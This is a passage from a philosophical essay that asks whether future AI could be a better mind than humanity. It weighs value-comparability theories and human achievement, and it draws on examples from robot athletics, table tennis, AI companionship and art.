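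Some philosophers think that vagueness is a kind of ignorance. On their view, there is an exact number of hairs below which a man is bald, although nobody can know what it is. If they are right, "better" would also have an exact boundary in Broome's configuration, and his view would differ much less from Regan's. Chang admits it is hard to say how this kind of ignorance differs from ordinary ignorance.

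### The logic of comparative words

Dorr and colleagues do not rely on any theory of value. They argue that all comparative expressions in natural languages obey a principle they call Comparability. Where F is an adjective such as "good", "funny" or "healthy", the principle is:

Provided that x and y are each at least as F as themselves, one or both of them must be at least as F as the other.

The opening condition excludes nonsensical cases. The square root of two is not even as tall as itself, so Comparability does not require it to be taller than, shorter than or as tall as the Eiffel Tower. Words must also keep the same meaning throughout. A seminar can be long in time and a street long in space, but these are different senses of "long". Given some standard assumptions about comparatives, Comparability is equivalent to trichotomy, so it rules out parity as well as incommensurability in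 Raz's sense.

Dorr and colleagues report that linguists who study the meaning of comparatives mostly assume Comparability but have not explicitly argued for it. Dorr and colleagues' own first argument for it appeals to ordinary reasoning. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, it seems to follow that Kyle's is better. This would not follow if two papers could be incomparable, because Taylor's might be neither as good as Kyle's nor worse. Yet the inference sounds fine with any adjective, including ones that cover many respects.

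An opponent could say that we make this inference because we take for granted that the papers are comparable. Dorr and colleagues reply with a test. Suppose Taylor's paper is better written than Kyle's but has more mistakes, and someone remarks that even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, Taylor will get only an A minus. If talk of one paper being as good as another presupposed that the two were comparable, this remark should sound presumptuous, but it sounds ordinary.

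Dorr and colleagues also question the small-improvement argument. When the chair of a hiring committee calls two candidates' CVs equally good, it would be silly to object that one extra course taught by the first candidate would have made her CV better than the second's. In everyday speech, people call things equal if they are close enough. Dorr and colleagues suspect that the argument starts with this loose standard, on which law and music are equally good, and switches to a stricter one when somebody mentions a small rise in salary.

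### A good thing is better than one that isn't good

Dorr and colleagues' other main argument uses a principle they call Strong Monotonicity. If Kara is healthy and Sam is not, then Kara is healthier than Sam. Likewise, a good career is better than one that isn't good. The principle seems obvious, and people can accept it without any view about Comparability. Dorr and colleagues combine it with the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist.

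1. Suppose that a clarinet career is incomparable with a legal career, and that it would still be incomparable with it if it paid $10 more a year.
2. Nothing in the example depends on the exact salary. So for any two otherwise similar clarinet careers that are $10 apart, some legal career is incomparable with both.
3. By going back and forth between clarinet and legal careers, we can therefore link any two such clarinet careers by a chain in which neighbours are always incomparable.
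4. A good career is better than one that isn't good.
5. If two careers are incomparable, then, either both are good or neither is.
6. So either every career in the chain is good or none of them is.

A chain from a clarinet career that pays $20,000 to one that pays $80,000 has 6,000 raises of $10, and so 12,000 links. If the career that pays $80,000 is good, the one that pays $20,000 must be good too, and we could extend the chain to careers that pay almost nothing. Since some careers are good and others are not, one of the premises must be false. Dorr and colleagues reject step 1.

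Someone who believes in incomparability could reject step 2 instead. Perhaps clarinet careers become good at $60,000, and no legal career is incomparable both with a clarinet career paying just under that and with one paying just over it. Dorr and colleagues call such a point a bottleneck and think it is arbitrary, because weighing law against music is just as hard at $60,000 as at any other salary. More bottlenecks would also be needed. A very good career is better than one that isn't very good, and one of the best careers is better than one that isn't among the best, so "very good" and "among the best" each require their own bottleneck. With enough bottlenecks, hardly any incomparable pairs would be left.

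The alternative is to reject step 4. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity and defends the possibility that some things are incomparable in value. Even if this reply succeeds, the argument from Taylor's and Kyle's papers remains, because it does not use that principle.

We can use weightings again to show what rejecting step 4 would involve. Suppose that careers differ only in service to others and artistic value, that service may have anything from 0.4 to 0.6 of the weight, and that a career is good if and only if its overall score is at least 6 on every admissible weighting. Career A scores 6 for both, so its overall score is always 6 and it is good. Career B scores 10 for service and 2 for artistic value, so its overall score ranges from 5.2 to 6.8 and it is not good. But B scores higher than A whenever service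 has more than half the weight, so A is not better than B, and step 4 fails.

Dorr and colleagues could reply that B is a borderline case of a good career. Step 4 holds on any single weighting, because B is good on every weighting that puts it ahead of A. The disagreement about step 4 therefore depends on an earlier one, about what to say if B is good on some weightings but not on others. A believer in incomparability can say that it is then false that B is good, while a believer in vagueness will say only that B is not definitely good.

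Comparability also has consequences that many people will find hard to accept. In *Consequences of comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) treat preferring tea to coffee as the same as liking tea more. They infer that everyone who has any preferences about two things either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them, however torn they feel. They also argue that there is almost always one particular thing a person ought to do. They acknowledge that some readers will treat these conclusions as reasons to reject Comparability. Someone who is sure that the choice between law and the clarinet was open may well be one of them.

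Someone who accepts Comparability can still define a new relation that leaves some pairs unranked, such as ranking higher on every admissible weighting. Dorr and colleagues do not object to this, as long as nobody confuses the new relation with the ordinary meaning of "better". A defender of humanity could therefore restate the reply in terms of weightings, but a successionist who used "better" in its ordinary sense could say that the restated reply does not address their claim.

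### "AI is better than humanity" on each view

Suppose humanity and some future AI are a hard case, meaning that careful judges who know all about both still can't rank them as minds. The table shows what each view implies for the successionist's claim.

| View of hard cases | "AI is better than humanity" | The successionist's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurability or parity | False | Shown false |
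| Vagueness | Neither true nor false | Unsupported |
| Ignorance | True or false, but nobody knows which | Unsupported |
| Comparability on its own | True unless humanity is at least as good | Unsupported |

The entry for vagueness follows Broome. Dorr and colleagues think that a borderline claim is either true or false, though not definitely either, so on their version the successionist's claim may be true but is not definitely true. Comparability is compatible with both vagueness and ignorance, because it implies that either AI is at least as good as humanity or humanity is at least as good as AI, without settling which. An exact tie between two such different minds would be very unlikely, so if Comparability is correct, one of them is probably better, and it could be humanity.

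A defender of humanity can also accept Comparability but deny that it applies to people and machines. If a machine that merely calculates is not a mind at all, it is not even as good a mind as itself, so the principle does not cover it. Or "excellent" may mean different things when applied to a person and to a machine, as "long" does when applied to seminars and streets. In either case, the successionist could not truthfully call AI the better mind. But it becomes harder to deny that Comparability applies once people and machines do many of the same things.

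The reply also has to change, because step 4 states that AI is not better overall. If vagueness is the right account, that statement is also neither true nor false, and the defender of humanity should claim only that it isn't true that AI is better. If ignorance is the right account, the defender should claim only that nobody knows that AI is better. Premise 3 needs similar care, because there may be one correct weighting, and it may favour AI. Step 6 still holds after either change, since a case for succession lacks support if it depends on a claim that is not true or that nobody has good reason to believe.

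Ignorance is the least comfortable of these views for a defender of humanity, because it allows evidence for the successionist's claim to build up gradually. In the configuration with the invented scores, suppose that one weight for cognition is correct and that every value from 0.2 to 0.4 is equally likely. A machine that scores 3 for friendship leads only if the weight is above 0.375, so the probability that it is better is 12.5%. If its friendship score rises to 7, it leads whenever the weight is above 0.25, and the probability rises to 75%. If the two minds are incommensurable or on a par throughout the zone, the same improvement doesn't support the successionist's claim, and it remains false that the machine is better until its friendship score exceeds 8.25.

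## Embodied skill, friendship and art beside machine feats of cognition

Which mind comes out ahead depends on what we think is excellent about friendship. In the invented scores, the machine has 3 points out of 10 for friendship. If those points measure how strongly people feel they have made a friend after talking to it, a good enough machine might score 9 and would then be the better mind on every weighting that gives cognition between 0.2 and 0.4 of the total. But if they measure whether the machine is really anyone's friend, which requires caring about somebody, a machine that cares about nobody would score 0, and the human would lead on all the same weightings.

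An excellence can lie in a result, in an achievement or in a relation between particular people. If your brother bakes your wedding cake, the result may be excellent because the cake is delicious. Baking it may also be an achievement, because he spent six months learning to do the sugar work. And it matters that he made it for you, because he is your brother. A cake can have some of these excellences without the others. An identical cake from a factory would taste just as good, but your brother would have achieved nothing. If a neighbour had learnt the sugar work and baked the cake, the achievement would be as great, but the cake wouldn't be your brother's present.

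A machine matches us in any excellence that depends only on results if its results are equally good. To match an achievement, it must also produce the result in the right way. It can't take over a relationship between two people, though it might have relationships of its own.

People who say that a human excellence survives machine success may also mean either that what humans do is still excellent or that humans are still ahead. An amateur cellist plays no worse because professionals exist, but the professionals are better cellists. Premise 2 of the reply requires humans to stay ahead in some respect that counts, so it isn't enough that human skill, friendship and art keep their value.

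### Right answers and achievements

On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score by an AI system rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Both count correct answers. Someone who only wants the answer to a problem has no reason to prefer a human's answer to an equally reliable one from a machine. If excellence in mathematics consisted of getting such answers, there would be little in mathematics that humans still do better than AI.

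In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee retired in 2019, saying that even if he became the best player, there would be "an entity that cannot be defeated". In *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, Karlan asks whether programs like AlphaGo diminish the achievements of players like Lee.

Karlan starts from Gwen Bradford's theory of achievement. Her examples of achievements include running a marathon, winning at chess and baking a perfect soufflé (Bradford 2016, in *Featured Philosop-her*). As Karlan summarises her theory, an achievement is a difficult process that ends in an outcome the person competently causes. Someone who takes a helicopter to the top of Everest reaches the same place as a climber but has not achieved the same thing. For Bradford, competence means having enough justified true beliefs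 about what one is doing.

Difficulty also makes achievements valuable on this theory. Bradford compares two novelists who write equally good books, one easily and the other despite great personal and professional obstacles. She thinks the second novelist's achievement is worth more, because overcoming obstacles exercises the will, and exercising the will is good in itself.

Karlan doubts that AlphaGo achieves anything by this standard. Learning Go was not difficult for it in any obvious sense, since it can play millions of games in the time a person needs for tens or hundreds. It also doesn't seem to have the kind of beliefs and desires that would let it act for reasons. In *Artificial achievements* (2023), Kieval argues instead that AlphaGo's victory has the essential features of an achievement as Bradford describes them, and that the achievement belongs to the system itself. Part of his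 case is that such systems often succeed by novel and insightful methods that even their designers cannot follow, which makes it awkward to give the designers all the credit.

Karlan's side of this disagreement is less secure than it looks. He argues that achievements need not be difficult, using the example of a violinist who pops into existence with a virtuoso's abilities and plays a Paganini concerto flawlessly three seconds later. If that performance is an achievement, AlphaGo's lack of struggle doesn't rule out its victory being one. Karlan also rejects Bradford's definition of competence in terms of justified true beliefs and prefers one based on an agent's capacities and dispositions. AlphaGo has a stable capacity to find strong moves. His remaining argument is that AlphaGo is not an agent, but he sees no reason in principle why a sufficiently complicated AI system could not be one.

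Keeping the difficulty requirement could protect the value of human mathematics. On Bradford's account, a woman who struggles for a year to prove a lemma has done something more valuable than a machine that proves it in a second, however good the machine's proof. But the same reasoning favours a slow mathematician over a brilliant one who finds the lemma easy. It also implies that we could make human achievements more valuable by making humans worse at mathematics, provided they still succeeded. A successionist could fairly reply that a standard on which weaker minds achieve more is a strange way to rank minds.

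In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019), Hirji objects to the emphasis on effort for a related reason. In her example, as Karlan describes it, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England are equally gifted poets. The brother has every opportunity and becomes famous for superb poems. The sister has to fit her writing around domestic work, and her poems are not nearly as good. If difficulty adds value, her struggle should make up for at least some of what her poems lack. Hirji rejects this conclusion, because a sexist society has wronged the sister by keeping her from developing her abilities.

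Hirji proposes that an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of a range of valuable capacities, of which the will is only one. This account of the two poets is more plausible, but it also makes it easier to count what machines do as achievement. A system without a will might still exercise creativity or understanding. A defender of humanity who denies that it achieves anything would have to argue separately that it lacks each capacity.

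Lee's Go therefore keeps its value whatever we decide about AlphaGo. Karlan notes that perfectionists want people to develop distinctively human capacities, but that other beings could have these capacities too. If we discovered aliens who exercised their wills just as we do, human self-discipline would be no less worthwhile. Karlan offers this as a reason not to despair over strong machines, but it doesn't show that human achievements are greater than theirs. If the aliens had stronger wills than ours, their achievements might be greater.

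An achievement can also keep its value and still become rarer. Karlan discusses AlphaFold, a program that predicts how proteins fold, a task that used to take human skill and ingenuity. Doing this by hand might still be worth learning, but universities paid experts for useful predictions, and universities may stop once a program supplies them. Chess shows that this need not happen. Programs have beaten every human for more than twenty years, yet many people still play, and grandmasters have adopted openings that the programs found. But most mathematicians and scientists depend on people needing their results, while chess players never depended on anyone needing their moves.

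### Running against machines

Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* reports that robots beat the men's world records for the 100, 400 and 1,500 metres and the high jump at the second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026. A robot called Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres in 8.64 seconds. It also won the 400 metres, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). The half-marathon time below comes from a separate race in Beijing that April, described in Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026).

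| Distance | Robot | Human record | Robot's time is shorter by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 9.8% |
| 400 metres | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 11.3% |
| Half-marathon | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s | 12.0% |

The robots ran in their own categories and under their own conditions, so their times do not replace the human records. Xinhua's *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (2026) reports that the finalists in the 100 metres collapsed one by one after the finish line and that helpers carried some off on stretchers. The half-marathon winner, made by the smartphone company Honor, had simple blade-like limbs and a liquid cooling system for its motors. Another Honor robot finished in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person was controlling it remotely, so the organisers added 20% to its time, making it about 58 minutes. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts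 time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that about 40% of the robots ran without remote control.

Few of these limitations look permanent. The winning robot in the same half-marathon a year earlier took 2 hours and 40 minutes. Defending the value of human running by pointing to robots' falls would therefore be unwise.

Usain Bolt ran 100 metres in 9.58 seconds. Cars and cheetahs can cover the distance faster, but nobody thinks less of him for it. Karlan makes the same point with a fighter jet, which could outpace Bolt without casting doubt on his achievement. If the excellence of a sprint lay only in its result, the time on the stopwatch, the jet would be the better sprinter.

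A robot that runs on two legs is a closer rival to Bolt than a jet is, and one day a robot may run with a stride that coaches admire. It would still be doing something different from Bolt. He had to run his time with a human body, with muscles that tire and a frame he couldn't redesign. Honor's engineers could choose their robot's limbs and pump coolant past its motors. Their work was also difficult, but it was engineering, and they deserve much of the credit for the robot's time.

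Most of the value of a great performance lies in the performance itself, so a runner loses little when something faster comes along. Bolt's run would have been nearly as fine an achievement if another man had run 9.57. One objection is that anyone can look good in a narrow enough class of competitors. Karlan himself points out that if the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, being the best of them would be worth little. But this objection counts only against the value of being first.

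For the same reason, the sprint supports the defender of humanity less than it seems to. To hold that human running is still an achievement, we only have to accept that how someone produces a result can matter as well as the result. It is harder to show that humans are still ahead. If the robot's run is no achievement, since the robot neither tries nor understands what it is doing, then humans lead in athletic achievement. But if future robots do try, and find some things hard, they could have athletic achievements too, and we would have to compare theirs with ours.

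### Table tennis against people

Table tennis, unlike sprinting, requires an opponent, and Sony's robot Ace has now played professionals. Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players and lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports wins over seven of eight professionals between February and April 2026. Mukai, Adodin and colleagues' *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (2026) puts the figure for the spring at eight out of nine.

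Sony AI's table lists nine sessions, five of which were internal and had no external umpires. In the other four, Ace won all its matches against Miyuu Kihara, then 26th in the world, and Miu Hirano, who has two Olympic silver medals. It won half its matches against one of the two men it faced and a third against the other. All the professionals were playing Ace for the first time, so they had little chance to learn its habits, while Sony's engineers had trained it partly on shots from earlier matches. The professionals could still put much more spin on the ball than Ace could.

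Ace's body is also very different from a human player's. It has a six-jointed arm mounted on rails that move it around its half of the court, and it follows the ball with nine synchronised cameras. A separate machine feeds it balls, and it serves with one hand, which the rules normally allow only for players with a physical disability. The players don't change ends, for safety reasons. Humanoid robots are some way behind Ace. The one in *HITTER* (2025) returned 24 of the 26 balls researchers threw to it, and kept up a 106-shot rally with a person. At the Beijing games, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026), the humanoids in the table tennis event had no onboard vision and relied on ten cameras around the table.

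Ace can win at table tennis without a human player's skill of watching the ball while running and keeping her balance. Ace has more "embodied skill" than nearly everyone if the term means hitting the ball back well. But the term could also mean coordinating one's own eyes, limbs and balance, which is a different skill from Ace's, and Hirano might still be better at it. A successionist will point out that engineers could put the cameras in the robot's head.

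Hirano noticed another difference. When she plays a person, she tries to work out what her opponent expects, presses harder when the opponent seems discouraged, and hopes that someone desperate to win will make mistakes. Against Ace, she told Sony AI, "there's none of that," and she found Ace harder to play as a result. A match against Ace therefore leaves out reading another person under pressure, which good players do well. Ace beats people partly because it has no state of mind for them to read, so its victories show that it can win without this skill, but not that it is better at it.

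This part of table tennis lies in what two players do to each other, and it will exist as long as people play one another. Machines may even improve the rest. Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympic player quoted in Nature Asia (2026), saw Ace play a shot he had never thought possible and came to believe that a human could play it too. Hirano thought top players would want to practise against Ace, and neither of them suggested that playing was now pointless.

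### Feeling befriended and being befriended

Friendship fits the idea of an excellence in a relation better than sport does. For Aristotle, friends wish each other well, each knows that the other does, and they share a life. The goodwill has to be for the other person's sake. A collector may hope his vintage car lasts for decades, but he hopes so for his own sake, not the car's. The goodwill also has to be mutual. A fan may wish a singer well for thirty years without being her friend, because she has never heard of him. Two colleagues who secretly admire each other are not yet friends either, since neither knows how the other feels.

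Imagine a widow who writes to a man every week for ten years and thinks of him as her closest friend. He is a fraudster who copies his warm replies out of a manual. When she finds out, she will probably say that she never had a friend, rather than that she has lost one. Feeling befriended was a real benefit, and it may have made her less lonely, but it was an effect the letters had on her. Actually being befriended required something from him that he never gave.

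AI companions, chatbots designed for long-running personal conversation, raise the same issue without the fraud. Suppose researchers randomly assigned lonely volunteers to use a companion or keep a diary for a month, then asked both groups how lonely they felt. If the companion's users improved more, that would be good evidence that it made people feel better. But no questionnaire about users' feelings can reveal whether the companion wishes them well. The widow would also have given encouraging answers in her ninth year. A bad outcome would tell us equally little about friendship, because real friends sometimes make each other miserable.

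Whether a companion could wish someone well depends on what goodwill is. If it is only a stable tendency to act for a person's good, a carefully trained companion may already have some. But a thermostat keeps people warm without wishing them well. If goodwill requires caring how things go for the person, the companion must be able to care. The knowledge condition then matters too, because a user who wrongly believes that her companion cares does not know that it does, just as the widow did not know this about her correspondent.

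Whether an AI companion can share a life with someone depends partly on how it is built. It can store years of conversation and refer to them later. But the same system may be talking to a million other people, and its makers can copy it or replace it overnight with a new version that has the old conversations on file. If two copies both have your conversations about your divorce, it is unclear which of them supported you through it. People become attached to a particular friend, not just to a set of good qualities. If someone replaced your oldest friend with a kinder and funnier stranger, you would still have lost your friend, even though the stranger was better company.

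The success of machines therefore poses little threat to the value of human friendship. A machine companion that is always patient and awake does not make your friend a worse friend, any more than the stranger does. This claim requires only that something besides how people feel can matter in a friendship, which anyone who accepts perfectionism already believes.

It is harder to show that humans are ahead. No machine can have your particular friendship with someone, but that is no more useful for comparing minds than the fact that machines don't have human parents. The comparison needs something more general, such as the capacity for friendship. If machines can't care about anyone, they lack that capacity entirely and humans lead by a wide margin. If some future machines do care, they might form friendships with people or with one another that last for centuries. The human lead therefore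 depends on what goes on inside machines, and companies have a strong incentive to build companions that seem to care whether or not they do.

### Originals, copies and authors

A painting can be excellent as a result, because of how it looks, and as an achievement, because of what the painter did. In *Creativity, Skill, and Achievement*, Rimmer (2017) illustrates the difference by asking why anyone should value an original more than an indistinguishable copy. The reliability of the creative process behind the original doesn't explain why. In an example Rimmer takes from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, a good cup of coffee is no better for coming out of a reliable machine than out of a faulty one that happened to work.

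Rimmer argues instead that creativity is an achievement, and that under certain conditions this can make creative works valuable for their own sake. He adds the conditions partly because of inventive torturers, whose new methods nobody should value. An exact copy may be as beautiful as the original, but the copyist did not achieve what the painter did.

Some philosophers of art think this brings in something irrelevant. On the view Rimmer calls Aesthetic Empiricism, appreciating art is closely tied to experiencing the work itself, and the artist's skill or creativity doesn't matter. Anyone who holds this view should judge an AI system's picture to be as good as a person's if it looks as good.

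Experiments can help separate how viewers judge a picture from how they respond to its authorship. Researchers should compare results by showing people human and AI pictures without saying which is which, and study authorship by showing everyone the same pictures and changing only the labels. Suppose viewers rated both kinds equally without labels, but rated any picture lower when it was labelled as machine-made. The unlabelled ratings would suggest that the AI's results were as good, at least to those viewers. The drop could come from prejudice against machines, or from viewers valuing a picture partly as a person's achievement.

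A further experiment could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could label the same picture as a hand-made copy, as a sketch that took an artist two minutes, or as the product of two years' work. If those labels also changed the ratings, viewers would be responding to achievement in general, and the effect of the AI label would look less like prejudice. We would still learn only what people value, and an empiricist about art could reply that they are all making the same mistake.

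Rimmer thinks it makes no sense to praise an AI for a valuable novelty, just as it makes no sense to praise a bird for a new and lovely song, though the programmer may deserve some credit. He draws a comparison with unearned natural capacities, such as being double-jointed. But human talent and opportunities are also partly unearned. Plato was lucky to have Socrates as a teacher, and as Rimmer says, this did not make him less creative. In any case, someone can be excellent at something without deserving credit for it. The violinist who pops into existence has earned nothing, but anyone who heard him play the Paganini would think he was an excellent musician. Even if an AI system deserves no praise, it may still make excellent art.

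Some works also matter because of who is speaking in them. Suppose a father writes a poem about the death of his son, and a machine that has never lost anyone produces the same words by chance. Only the father's poem conveys what the loss was like for someone who lived through it. This excellence depends on the poem's relation to the father and his son. Plenty of art, such as a fugue or a wallpaper pattern, need not convey anyone's experience, so human artists have less of an advantage there.

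How human art compares with machine art therefore varies from one kind of work to another. Judged as results, human works are as good as ever, but machines can match or surpass them. Human works have additional value as achievements and as testimony, though claiming this requires rejecting Aesthetic Empiricism. A machine with losses of its own to write about could offer testimony too, but its poems would be about its own life rather than ours.

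### Vallor on the word "superhuman"

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks that calling AI "superhuman" concedes too much. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she describes a disagreement with Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, at a conference in September 2023. She asked how a system without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. On his website, Bengio defines superhuman AI as AI that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks." Vallor asks whether anything a human being does counts as a task.

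Her counterexample is playing with your child, which is intelligent behaviour, but a parent who treats it as a search for the most efficient solution is doing it wrong. She finds OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence, as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, even narrower. She thinks that if people get used to measuring minds this way, they will come to see themselves as slow and inefficient machines.

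Talk of tasks tends to favour results. We usually count a task as completed when the right outcome exists, whoever brought it about. A screen can complete the task of keeping a child amused for an hour, but no other person or machine can be that child's father on his behalf. If we list what matters in a mind as tasks, we therefore leave out most of what achievements and relations contribute before the comparison starts.

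Bengio first responded by asking Vallor whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations as a brain. This doesn't answer her question about existing systems, which might lack empathy even if silicon could support it. Vallor rejects computational theories of the mind as mistaken or incomplete, yet she allows that the brain might at bottom be a kind of biological computer. If it is, her criticism doesn't rule out a future machine with self-reflection and empathy. She also describes today's AI by its mechanism, as something that calculates paths through a mathematical space and returns words or pixels. But describing a person as cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals would leave out empathy too, so a description of the mechanism alone can't show that a system lacks it.

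The word "superhuman" can also be defended more modestly, as a claim about a single activity. Someone worried about losing control of an AI system needs to know what it can do much more than whether it could love anyone. Colossus, the British wartime computer that Vallor mentions, was superhuman at breaking codes, and saying so doesn't imply that people are nothing but code-breakers. Vallor agrees with Bengio that powerful AI is dangerous and needs better governance, and says only that he could argue for this without the word. Her complaint applies better to successionists like Faggella, who infer what AI is worth from what it can do.

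Vallor's own definition of "superhuman" is close to dominance. She says a superhuman being has the powers that humans have plus others, or has human powers to a greater degree. Superman qualifies because he loves, grieves and doubts as people do, and can also fly. Cheetahs outrun us, but we don't call them superhuman because they lack so many other human powers. By this standard, a machine that proves every theorem but cannot care about anyone is not superhuman. A successionist can accept that the machine isn't superhuman and still argue that its theorems matter more than the ability to care.

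## How AI could be better overall without being better at everything

A successionist can argue that AI is better than people overall without claiming that it is better at everything. A machine might be so much better at cognition that its failings as a friend would hardly matter, or understanding might outrank friendship altogether. Perfectionists already rank some lives that mix excellences in different proportions, so perhaps they can rank minds the same way. A later machine might also have every human excellence, even if no present one does.

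### A very large lead in cognition

Chang holds that an outstanding example of a value is almost always better than a very poor example from another field, as Mozart is better than a terrible sculptor. If machines keep improving and people stay much as they are, the gap between AI and humans might one day be like the gap between Mozart and the sculptor, and any parity between humans and AI would have been temporary.

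The invented scores for embodied skill, friendship, art and cognition were 8, 9, 7 and 5 for the human and 5, 3, 7 and 10 for the machine. Suppose engineers raise the machine's cognition to 100 and change nothing else. The units stay the same, so this is a real improvement, not a change of scale. With weight w on cognition and the remaining weight split equally among the other three, the human still scores 8 − 3w overall, while the machine now scores 5 + 95w. The machine leads once w passes 3/98, or about 0.03, compared with 0.375 before the improvement.

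The machine ranks higher overall whenever c, its score for cognition, is greater than 2 + 3/w, where w is the weight given to cognition. Someone who gives cognition only a hundredth of the weight must rank the machine higher once its cognition score passes 302. If every admissible weighting gives cognition at least some fixed minimum weight, however small, a large enough lead in cognition puts the machine ahead on all of them.

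A successionist can call AI's lead vast without scoring it in points. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, compares achieving a lifetime goal with enjoying a gourmet meal. Achieving the goal does far more to make your life go well, though it is hard to believe in a unit of well-being that would make it 6.4 times better. But Chang is comparing contributions to a good life, while the successionist is comparing minds. A vast lead in cognition makes AI vastly more excellent as a mind only if extra cognition keeps adding to that excellence.

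The comparison with Mozart also requires humans to be poor examples of a mind, not just poor at cognition. The terrible sculptor has almost no merit as a creative artist, but a person with deep friendships, some artistic talent and modest powers of calculation has considerable merit as a mind. A successionist might answer that she is poor by the standard of what minds could be. Her friendships may be poor by that standard too, since nobody knows how deep a friendship could get, but the machine's friendships are worse. So the comparison with Mozart does not settle whether the machine is better overall, and the successionist has to rely on the weighted scores.

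### Whether more cognition keeps adding value

In the calculation, going from 90 to 100 in cognition counted as much as going from 0 to 10. Suppose instead that the first ten points count in full and that, after that, each doubling of the score adds one point of value. A score of 100 is then worth about 13.3, and the machine leads only if cognition has more than about 26.5% of the weight. With a lower weight, the machine can still take the lead, but it needs a higher score. If cognition has 10% of the weight, that score is about 42 million.

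An upper limit on the value of cognition would help the defender of humanity more. Suppose each further ten points of cognition are worth half as much as the ten before. The value of cognition then approaches 20 but never reaches it, so the machine cannot lead, however high it scores on cognition, unless cognition has more than a sixth of the weight.

Some cognitive excellences seem to have a limit. A valid proof can't become more valid, and someone who never makes a mistake in arithmetic can't make fewer. But understanding may be different, because there might always be something deeper to understand. The philosopher Thomas Hurka's theory of the value of knowledge seems to set no limit. As Kraut explains in a review of Hurka's 2011 book *The Best Things in Life*, if four isolated facts are worth one unit each, a truth that explains all four is worth five, one for itself and one for each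 fact. By the same rule, a truth that explains four such truths is worth 21, and a truth at the top of ten such levels is worth nearly 350,000. On this theory, a machine with deeper theories than ours could keep increasing its lead over us.

Kraut objects that this makes the lives of theoretical physicists better than nearly everyone else's. A historian who writes a biography of Hitler is an expert on one country in a short period, and she may think that accidents explain more than laws do. Kraut also argues that Aristotle did something worthwhile in studying biology, although his theories depended on things that don't exist, such as permanent species. We can admire the depth of his curiosity. If the excellence lies in that curiosity, a machine does not become a hundred times more excellent by holding a hundred times as many explanations.

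Hurka similarly values achievements by how many levels of sub-goals a plan has and how widely it changes the world. Kraut points out that carefully demolishing every building on Earth and saving the materials would then be a great achievement, even if nobody had any reason to do it. A paperclip maximiser that took a galaxy apart would have achieved even more. Kraut proposes instead that difficult activities are good when they develop valuable capacities of mind or body. A successionist could accept this and say that AI has such capacities to a very high degree. But the scale of a machine's actions would no longer show how excellent it is, and the successionist would have to argue that the capacities themselves keep getting better without limit.

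### How much improvement parity can survive

Small improvements don't end parity, but Carlson thinks large ones should. On this view, if A is on a par with B, anything much better than A should also be better than B. Chrisoula Andreou, a philosopher at the University of Utah, disagrees in her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection.

She imagines someone inclined to both compassion and philosophy who could spend her summer volunteering at a homeless shelter or finishing a philosophy manuscript, where neither plan is better. If the first plan also included giving a needy child a temporary foster home, it would be much better than before, but it still might not be better than finishing the manuscript.

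Andreou uses the example of a prize for dissertations from different disciplines to explain how two such plans can still be comparable. The judges sort the entries into classes such as "marginal", "good" and "excellent". Two physics dissertations are both good, though one is considerably better than the other, and a creative-writing dissertation is also good. If the judges can't rank the creative-writing dissertation against either of the others, they can't split "good" into an upper and a lower class that put the two physics dissertations in different classes. Everything in the upper class would have to be better than everything in the lower one, so the creative-writing dissertation wouldn't fit in either. All three therefore belong to one wide class, and things that share a class but can't be ranked against each other are on a par.

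A boundary between classes exists only if everything above it is better than everything below it. A successionist who says that a machine with 100 for cognition has entered a class that no human reaches must first show that everything in that class is better than every human, including the wisest and kindest people who have ever lived. Likewise, a defender of humanity can't assume that the machine is still in our class.

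The weightings give a rough idea of how much the machine might improve while the two minds remain on a par. If cognition can have any weight from 0.2 to 0.4, neither mind leads on every weighting while the machine's cognition score is between 9.5 and 17. Raising that score from 10 to 16 therefore leaves the two unranked, but raising it to 100 puts the machine ahead on every weighting. If the lowest admissible weight were 0.02, they would stay unranked up to a score of 152. A wider range of admissible weightings allows the machine to improve more without ending parity.

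Someone who wants no improvement in AI to make it better than humans overall might prefer to call the two minds incomparable. Mozaffar Qizilbash, another contributor to the collection, suggests that if two things are on a par, a large enough change in one would make it better or worse than the other, whereas no such change would rank incomparable things. Boot treats two things as incomparable overall if even a large improvement in one doesn't make it the better of the two. In a talk on this "huge-improvement argument", Andreou suggests a way around it. She thinks that if anything is incomparable, at least one of the things compared can't readily be called good, bad or fairly neutral overall. A brilliant and cruel machine might be like that. But a kind person and a brilliant, harmless machine both seem to be good minds, so her account gives no reason to think them incomparable.

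The reply is therefore weaker against very large leads than against today's differences. Its defender can argue that the value of cognition has a limit, or that cognition may have very little weight. A defender who accepts weighted scores but makes neither claim has to admit that some machine would be better overall.

### Excellences that outrank any amount of another

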